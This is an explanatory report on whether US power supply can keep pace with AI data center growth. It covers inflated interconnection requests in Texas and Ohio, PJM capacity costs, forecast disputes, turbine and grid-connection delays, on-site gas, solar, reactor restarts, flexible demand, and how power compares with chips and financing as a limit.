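ERCOT's forecasts imply that Texas must more than quadruple its energy production in six years, but ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy, grid regulators are close* (2026) reported that ERCOT itself considers them wrong because of the influx of data centers. In August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center on the list. ERCOT put its first group review on hold until mid-December. That review covers about 300 projects, nine in ten of them data centers, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

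### What happened when Ohio asked for money

The best evidence on how many requests are real comes from AEP Ohio, the state's largest utility and part of American Electric Power (AEP). *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026) reported that the utility had stopped taking on new data centers because 50 customers wanted a total of 30 GW. In 2025, Ohio's regulators approved a tariff for data centers, a set of prices and contract terms that required applicants to commit money in stages.

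Applicants first had 45 days to request an engineering study and pay for it. The law firm Vorys put the fee at $10,000 to $100,000. Those who went ahead then had to sign contracts with minimum monthly bills and exit fees. Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026) gives the results:

- requests before the tariff: 30,000 MW
- applicants who would pay for a study: about 13,000 MW
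- applicants who signed contracts: 5,642 MW

More than half of the demand disappeared when applicants had to pay for a study. A large data center costs billions of dollars, so a serious developer would hardly notice a $100,000 fee. Some applicants may have left because they expected the contract terms, and others may have moved their projects to other states, which would not reduce national demand. Still, only 19 percent of the requested capacity remained.

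The same figures show substantial real growth. AEP Ohio had already signed contracts for 12,219 MW before the tariff, which brings the total to almost 18 GW by 2035. Peak demand from all its customers combined has been 8 to 10.5 GW in recent years. A utility can therefore still need to supply far more power than it does now, even if its list of requests is heavily inflated.

If projects in Texas survived at Ohio's rate, 89 GW of the 474 GW would remain, about 80 GW of it for data centers. The Berkeley model implies about 104 GW of new connections nationwide between 2024 and 2030. Texas would have to account for more than three quarters of that total, which seems unlikely given how much developers are building elsewhere. The survival rate in Texas is therefore probably lower than Ohio's, at least for projects due by 2030. The 53.8 GW of potential customers that Dominion reports in Virginia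 deserves similar caution until it is clear how much of it is under binding contract.

### Forecasts and prices in the mid-Atlantic

A forecast that is too high can raise bills long before anyone builds a power plant. PJM Interconnection runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia and Ohio. It holds auctions to secure enough capacity for future peaks in demand, and it pays the winning power plants for promising to be available. If PJM forecasts more demand, it has to buy more capacity, and customers pay for it.

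The December 2025 auction, for the year beginning in June 2027, cost $16.4 billion. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $6.5 billion (40 percent) of this to data centers, according to Utility Dive (2026). The $6.5 billion covers both existing and forecast data centers, so it does not measure how much customers are paying for demand that may never appear.

The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, whose members pay these costs, argues that AEP Ohio's smaller list has not lowered the forecast the utility sends to PJM. It says the 30 GW figure was a claim for the media that AEP never used in planning. Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast* reported the association's estimate that the utility still overstates demand by at least 3.3 GW. Under the contracts, customers pay for at least 85 percent of the capacity they reserve, and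 the association says AEP treats this minimum bill as guaranteed demand.

AEP defends its forecast by saying that most of it rests on signed contracts. In a presentation to PJM, AEP (2025) reported that take-or-pay contracts, under which customers pay whether or not they use the power, backed 77 percent of projects through 2030. These contracts are strong evidence that a customer is serious, but weaker evidence of how much power it will draw, since a company may well reserve more than it uses. The most doubtful part of the forecast is a large jump in 2030, which AEP attributes to "very strong interest" from customers who want to sign but cannot yet because the grid lacks capacity. Ohio's experience suggests that forecasts should give such interest little weight until customers pay.

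### The sceptics' case

The energy analyst Amory Lovins thinks the US is repeating an old mistake. In 1999, the US coal industry predicted that information technology would need half the nation's electricity by 2020. According to Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, officials believed the prediction, and investors lost money on hundreds of unneeded power plants. The prediction was far too high. Koomey and Masanet estimate in *Understanding AI Energy Use* that even in 2024, all the world's computing equipment, including phones, networks and cryptocurrency mining, used only about 6 percent of global electricity.

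Lovins argues that forecasters extend growth in a few places, such as Northern Virginia, to the whole country, and that the resulting overbuilding could waste hundreds of billions of dollars. The three main US credit-rating agencies gave a similar warning in 2024 because more efficient technology could leave demand well below what companies had announced.

Utilities also have a financial interest in high forecasts. A regulated utility earns a return on what it builds, so expected growth helps to justify a larger construction program. AEP's five-year capital plan, for example, totals $78 billion, according to WYSU (2026). NextEra has the same interest, since its hub pipeline and the Dominion merger look more valuable if investors expect demand to surge. Developers gain too, because a promised connection makes a site more valuable. EPRI, as the industry's own institute, also has some interest.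 None of this proves that a given forecast is wrong, but it is a good reason to give less weight to forecasts from companies that want to build.

Koomey and Masanet claim less and are more convincing. Electricity use by data centers roughly doubled between 2000 and 2005, and extending that trend to 2018 would have predicted a further sixfold increase. Instead, companies focused on efficiency, growth slowed until 2010, and use then barely rose for eight years. Koomey and Masanet do not predict a repeat, and they acknowledge that demand for AI is outpacing efficiency gains. They recommend caution about all projections, including modest ones, and prefer a range of scenarios to a single number.

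### Replies and the record so far

The main reply to the sceptics is that much of the growth to 2028 is already under way, because developers have started building the data centers that make up most of EPRI's low scenario. EPRI's Tom Wilson also doubts that a sudden gain in efficiency would change demand quickly. He said in E&E News' *Data centers’ share of US electricity seen doubling by 2030* that a much better server would have to "scale up really rapidly" to affect demand through 2028.

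Spending by hyperscalers supports this view. EPRI finds that data center investment was already at unprecedented levels in early 2024 and has climbed steadily since. Forecasts of revenue from AI chips sold in 2030 also rose substantially during 2025, even though forecasts of the number sold fell by as much as half in the Berkeley update. The two moved in opposite directions because companies are buying fewer but larger chips that use more power.

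Upward revisions by forecasters show that their opinions have changed, but they are weaker evidence of future demand than people often suppose. EPRI raised its forecast largely because companies announced more projects, and those announcements are what the sceptics distrust.

Comparing forecasts with actual demand would be stronger evidence, but few such comparisons are possible yet. The update's figure of 192 TWh for 2024 is at the low end of the range in the laboratory's earlier report. The laboratory had overestimated how many AI chips companies installed in 2023 and 2024, and how intensively the chips ran when answering requests. This mildly supports the sceptics, although the new figure is also a model estimate rather than a meter reading. The update's forecast for 2028 is still in the middle of the old range because the laboratory now expects faster growth from a lower starting point.

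Lovins's strongest evidence in 2025 was that national electricity use had hardly responded to AI, falling in 2023 and rising 2 percent in 2024. Later estimates weaken that argument. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers' electricity use grew 14 percent in 2024 and 22 percent in 2025, and project growth of 29 percent for 2026.

Confidence in any of these forecasts should fall quickly for later years. Chip orders extend only six months to two years ahead, and EPRI expects demand after 2030 to depend mostly on projects not yet announced. Both forecasts end in 2030, two years before NextEra expects to finish the Texas and Pennsylvania hubs.

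## What delays new power, and whether it limits AI

NextEra's gas hubs in Texas and Pennsylvania received their first funding in August 2026 and should be complete in 2032. A gas plant can take as little as a year to build, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies. Hubs of this size are built in stages, but much of the time is spent waiting for equipment, permits, pipelines and grid connections.

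### Building a gas plant

Developers order turbines early because they take so long to arrive. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) put the wait at three to four years, up from about 18 months. The transformer that raises a plant's output to grid voltage takes just as long. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data on power and data centers, so it benefits when customers think power is scarce. CSIS, which doesn't sell such data, similarly said around early 2025 that a plant ordered then was unlikely to run before 2030.

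*What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, describes the permit and pipeline stages. The figure below for grid studies comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's latest data, which the American Public Power Association reported in July 2026.

| Step | Recent wait | Needed before |
| --- | --- | --- |
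| Turbine | 3 to 4 years | installation |
| Main transformer | 3 to 4 years | sending power to the grid |
| Air permit for a large plant | up to a year after a complete application | construction |
| Gas pipeline | 19 months for a 13-mile line in Louisiana | first test runs |
| Grid studies and agreement | over 3 years (median) | connection |
| Construction | a year or more | operation |

Done one after another, these steps would take roughly 13 years. Most can overlap, since a developer can pay for a turbine while the state reviews its air permit and the grid operator studies its connection. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate a total of four to six years for a combined-cycle plant, an efficient type that uses its exhaust heat to drive a second turbine. But overlapping the steps means the developer pays large deposits before it knows whether it can build.

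At its federal hubs, NextEra is putting down deposits on turbines before it has permits. The first units are due as early as the end of 2028, little more than two years after the funding. A new turbine order normally takes longer than that, so NextEra presumably reserved some delivery slots earlier.

Three manufacturers make about 85 percent of the world's gas turbines. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) gives their expansion plans:

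- GE Vernova: 20 GW a year by 2026 and 24 GW by 2028
- Siemens Energy: from 17 GW in 2024 to 22 GW a year in 2025 to 2027, and over 30 GW by 2028
- Mitsubishi Heavy: double its output over two years

GE Vernova and Siemens could therefore make about 245 GW of turbines from 2026 to 2030. The US provides only about 40 percent of GE Vernova's revenue and 20 percent of Siemens's. If turbine sales followed the same split, about 70 GW would go to American buyers of all kinds. AI companies could get more by outbidding other customers, and they already seem to be doing so. In late 2025, AI accounted for 65 percent of Siemens's most recent orders.

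The expansion has not yet shortened the wait. CSIS reported delivery dates stretching past 2028, and by September 2026 Holbrook and colleagues found the first open slots were past 2030. Buyers in a hurry can take over another buyer's delivery slot. In the clearest public case, the buyer paid 16 percent more than the original price, or 46 percent more with all costs included.

Gas plants have also become much more expensive. In 2024, Epoch AI used a construction cost of about $900 per kilowatt for a gas plant without carbon capture. The budgets for NextEra's hubs work out to about $3,100 per kilowatt in Texas and $4,000 in Pennsylvania. The real increase is probably smaller, because the 2024 figure leaves out interest during construction and the hub budgets may include pipelines and other infrastructure. But these extras would have to be large to explain a gap of more than threefold.

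### The interconnection queue

A grid operator has to check that a new plant won't overload its lines. *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026), from the magazine Works in Progress, explains the process. The operator simulates the grid at peak demand with the plant added, then estimates the cost of any upgrades. The developer can then withdraw. If it continues, the operator works out the physical connection and quotes the cost of that too. The two sides then sign an interconnection agreement, and the utility builds the upgrades.

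Developers don't know the cost of an upgrade until they apply, and applying has been cheap. Many therefore submit several requests or apply before they have a customer, as data center companies do. Almost 40 percent of withdrawals between 2020 and 2023 came after the first study. A withdrawal can also disrupt the projects behind it, because the operator may have assumed that the withdrawn project would pay for a shared upgrade. In an extreme case, a restudy raised the bill for a 242 MW wind farm from $33.5 million to $99 million when the farm was already running.

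Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory counted 2,061 GW of plants and storage waiting to connect to the US grid at the end of 2025, over one and a half times the capacity of every power plant in the country. Most of it will never be built. Of the capacity that developers requested between 2000 and 2020, 13 percent was running by the end of 2025 and 75 percent had withdrawn. Even among projects with a signed connection agreement, more than 40 percent of capacity withdraws.

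The queues are improving. By June 2026 they had shrunk to 1,919 GW, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), a newsletter from the laboratory's data partner. Plants that started up in the first half of the year had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 in 2025. Projects that withdrew had spent 21 months in the queue, down from 35. In 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, told operators to reform their procedures. Most now study projects in groups, which makes each withdrawal less disruptive. But some of the shrinkage is only administrative. PJM, the mid-Atlantic grid operator, removed 43 GW of old requests after telling developers to reapply.

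Gas projects in the queue have grown 66 percent since the end of 2024, to 305 GW. PV Tech's *80% of energy projects withdraw from ‘inefficient’ US grid queues* (2025) reported that 32 percent of the gas plants proposed between 2000 and 2018 came online, compared with 14 percent of solar farms. At that rate, almost 100 GW of the gas now waiting would get built. That is more than the 70 GW of turbines estimated above, although Mitsubishi and smaller makers would add to the supply. The supply of turbines may therefore limit new gas plants more than the queue does.

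PJM's experience supports this. About 57 GW of projects have finished their studies and have either signed or been offered an agreement. Since 2020, though, developers have dropped 24 GW of projects with signed agreements, largely because of problems with permits, supplies or financing. *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle of Reformed Interconnection* (2026) announced that PJM would study more than 200 GW of new projects within one to two years. Faster studies will help less if developers then wait four years for a turbine.

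### Connecting a data center

A data center goes through a separate process because it adds demand instead of supply. The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load, and may have to install transformers and circuit breakers or build new lines. Transmission lines typically take about ten years. CSIS reported waits of up to seven years for a connection in Northern Virginia. The dates utilities give are also unreliable. In a case that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues present as typical, a utility offers 500 MW for 2027 and later postpones it to 2029, often without paying a penalty.

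The region also needs enough generation to meet peak demand. PJM's auction for the year beginning in June 2027 fell about 6.5 GW short of its target, leaving a reserve of 14.4 percent instead of 20 percent.

States and utilities have traditionally set the terms for connecting customers, but FERC has begun to intervene. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to write clear rules for data centers located at power plants. It also opened a rulemaking, at the Energy Department's direction, on faster connections for loads above 20 MW, which includes any large AI data center.

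Texas has gone further with rules that took effect in July 2026. A data center that builds its own power plant can accept a cap on what it draws from the grid. For example, a 1,000 MW campus might agree never to draw more than 100 MW. A data center without a plant can connect at full size if the grid operator, ERCOT, can reduce its demand when lines are overloaded. Neither arrangement speeds up the studies, but both let more of a campus start before new lines are ready. Data centers at existing plants also face conditions. Interconnection.fyi's *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More* describes a 260 MW AI data center at a Texas wind farm that must cut its demand within 30 minutes in a grid emergency.

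### Gas plants at the data center

On-site generation avoids most of these waits. Small turbines derived from jet engines take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, compared with 36 to 48 for large combined-cycle plants. However, Epoch AI found that some of the small turbines cost over 50 percent more. Developers are also buying reciprocating engines, which burn gas in cylinders like a car engine, because utilities seldom compete for them. In an unusually fast case, Elon Musk's xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days, according to Ostrovsky.

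Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect on-site plants to power well over half of new US data centers from 2028. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of firm equipment orders for such plants, but only about 3 GW of US computing capacity should be running on them by the end of 2026.

Air permits are one obstacle. A plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides usually needs a full federal review. A 250 MW plant with good pollution controls, emitting 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, would emit about 241 tons if it ran all year. At the same rate, a 1 GW plant would emit almost four times the review threshold.

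Permit and pipeline problems have delayed Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico. The developer split its gas plant in two and asked for an emissions cap on each half just below 250 tons. State officials said they could not enforce limits so close to that threshold. The developer lowered the caps, but after 7,155 public comments it withdrew the applications and switched to fuel cells, which emit far less. In August 2026 the state's supreme court halted the new permit process. The gas pipeline was due that month but still had no approved route. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027 and full power in mid-2028. A larger budget would probably not have prevented much of this delay.

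An on-site plant also has to handle breakdowns and sudden changes in demand without help from the grid. At xAI's first Memphis data center, the chips' demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which can wear out a turbine's shaft, and the company added 150 MW of batteries. Spare generators are expensive, so some companies accept lower reliability. Meta aims for 99 percent availability at many of its AI data centers, which allows 88 hours of downtime a year, compared with about five minutes under the traditional standard of 99.999 percent.

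### Solar, batteries and old reactors

Solar farms need no gas, and air permits are much easier to get, but the system has to be very large. At a 30 percent capacity factor, running a 1 GW data center takes at least 3.3 GW of solar panels. Epoch AI estimates that solar needs about 30 square kilometers of land per gigawatt, so the farm would cover about 100 square kilometers, well over the area of Manhattan. Running the data center through twelve hours of darkness would take 12 gigawatt-hours of batteries, and cloudy weather would require more.

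Epoch AI cites a proposal that avoids some of this by adding gas backup. The proposal's supporters think such sites could open in about two years and that the Southwest has room for more than 1,000 GW of them. As of December 2025, Epoch AI knew of no gigawatt-scale data center that planned to run mainly on solar. Solar panels and batteries also supply too little current in a short circuit to trip ordinary breakers reliably, so an off-grid site needs extra equipment.

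Restarting closed reactors adds steady power, but few can be restarted. CSIS lists three candidates: Duane Arnold, Palisades in Michigan and a unit at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Together they have about 2.2 GW of capacity, and the other retired reactors are too far into demolition to restart. Upgrades to working reactors might add 3 GW. Restarts also may not be cheap. The federal loan for Duane Arnold is as much as $3,100 per kilowatt, about what NextEra's Texas gas hub will cost per kilowatt.

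### Cutting demand at peak times

Utilities build enough capacity for a few hours of extreme demand, and much of it is idle the rest of the time. One study, which both Epoch AI and Ostrovsky cite, estimates that the grid could support another 76 GW if data centers used 0.25 percent less energy over the year. That cut equals 22 hours of full shutdown, but in the study data centers would instead reduce their demand by roughly a quarter for about 85 hours. With a 1 percent cut, the estimate rises to 126 GW.

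Using less grid power during demand peaks looks like a small sacrifice compared with waiting for power, since even a one-month delay loses 8 percent of a year's computing. *Bridging the Gap* (Long and Lee, 2025) describes the peaks as lasting a few hours each, which batteries or backup generators could often cover.

The estimate depends on data centers cutting demand every time the grid needs it and on existing plants running much harder. Drawing 76 GW for almost the whole year takes about 660 TWh, roughly a sixth of current US consumption and slightly more than Lawrence Berkeley expects all data centers to use in 2030. Coal plants could run more, since they averaged only 42 percent of capacity in 2023, but many are old and would need more maintenance. Spare generation also can't reach a data center behind an overloaded line. Epoch AI itself worries that the estimate is too optimistic, because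 nobody has tried this approach at close to 100 GW.

Google has agreed to reduce demand at peak times in Indiana and Tennessee. Data center operators objected to PJM's proposal, which would have made cuts mandatory if too few of them volunteered, because it would have given them worse service than other customers. Flexible demand could probably add tens of gigawatts, but reaching 76 GW by 2030 would require far more cooperation than companies have shown so far.

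### The cost of power relative to chips

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that by 2030 the power for a training run would cost about 40 percent as much as the chips. The calculation starts with an H100 chip that costs $30,000 and needs 1.7 kilowatts:

1. A gas plant with carbon capture costs $2,500 per kilowatt, or about $4,000 per chip.
2. Running the plant adds about $2,000 per chip, which brings power to 20 percent of the chip's price.
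3. By 2030 a dollar should buy 8 times as much computing, which needs only 4 times less power per operation. Each dollar of chips therefore uses twice as much power, and 20 percent becomes 40.

The figure would have been closer to 25 percent at the 2024 construction cost for a plant without carbon capture. It rises to a little over 50 percent at the average cost of NextEra's two hubs, about $3,500 per kilowatt, even though these plants have no announced carbon capture.

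Power still accounts for a much smaller share of actual spending. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that chips cost about ten times as much as power in the most advanced data centers. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an off-grid plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that lenders committed $34.5 billion to buy just over 1 GW of Google's chips for Anthropic. At Holbrook and colleagues' estimate, a plant to run those chips would add about a seventh to that cost.

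Holbrook and colleagues also say that answering users' requests can earn $100 billion a year per gigawatt, enough to repay the plant in under 20 days. That is surely far above average revenue per gigawatt. Anthropic and OpenAI had combined annualized revenue of roughly $72 billion in the first half of 2026, while AI chips worldwide needed about 30 GW. Dividing the two gives $2.4 billion a year per gigawatt, although many of those chips belong to other companies or do training. Repaying a plant at that rate would take about two years of revenue. Power is still affordable, but the case for buying it at any price is less overwhelming.

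### Power, chips and financing as limits

CSIS calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing. A binding constraint is the input whose shortage limits growth, so that more of the other inputs would not help. CSIS's main evidence is that developers care more about how soon they can get power than about its price. It also says hyperscalers lack the power to run chips they already own. That would be conclusive if true on a large scale, but CSIS gives no count of idle chips. Its example of xAI in Memphis is evidence against its claim as much as for it, because the grid was slow but xAI started anyway by paying more to rent gas generators.

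Epoch AI argued in December 2025 that power would add "months — but not years" to construction. Ostrovsky said in July 2026 that US supply would "probably" keep up. Both argue that companies willing to pay for chips will also pay for power, and that US supply stopped growing because demand did, as steady electricity prices suggest.

The argument about money is stronger for one company than for the whole industry. A rich buyer can take someone else's turbine slot, but the total supply grows only as fast as factories can build turbines. Steady prices in the past are also weak evidence of how quickly utilities can respond now. CSIS estimates that the capacity utilities can rely on at peak times has not grown since 2010, because wind and solar replaced coal.

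Power supply could get tight if AI demand grows as Epoch AI forecasts, from 15 GW at the end of 2025 to 100 GW in 2030, or 17 GW a year. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the grid to gain about 15 GW of reliable capacity a year, rising to 20 GW by the end of the decade, but other customers need some of it. On-site plants and flexible demand would have to fill the gap. The 75 GW of on-site orders make that plausible if most of the equipment is installed on time.

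How long power is delayed depends mainly on whether a developer is willing to leave the grid. Project Jupiter's first gas looks likely to come eight or nine months late, while a utility connection can slip by two years. A delay of "months" is therefore a fair estimate for companies that build their own plants but too optimistic for those that wait for a utility.

Chips may be at least as scarce as power, since Lawrence Berkeley's forecast is based on limits in chip production. In 2024 Epoch AI traced the shortage to advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and to the memory itself. Buyers would probably cut their orders if many chips were sitting unused for lack of power, but orders keep rising.

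Financing looks like a weaker limit for now. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of debt for an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Most of the lending relied on promises from Google and the chipmaker Broadcom to cover some of the losses if payments stopped. Lenders without Broadcom's protection, who were also later in line for repayment, charged 8.5 percent interest instead of 5.75 percent. Smaller developers may find it much harder to raise money, especially for an off-grid plant, because lenders want them to have a customer first, and customers want proof that the power will arrive.

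The best-documented case of a site short of power is OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas. The Information reported that the campus could grow to 20 buildings, but that the grid could supply only eight until new transmission lines were ready several years later. Transformers were so scarce that OpenAI almost considered assembling its own. The first eight buildings were planned to have 1.2 GW running in mid-2026, but had only 0.3 GW running in April, according to Epoch AI. This does not show that a lack of power caused the shortfall. By April, OpenAI and its partners had six more US sites under construction.
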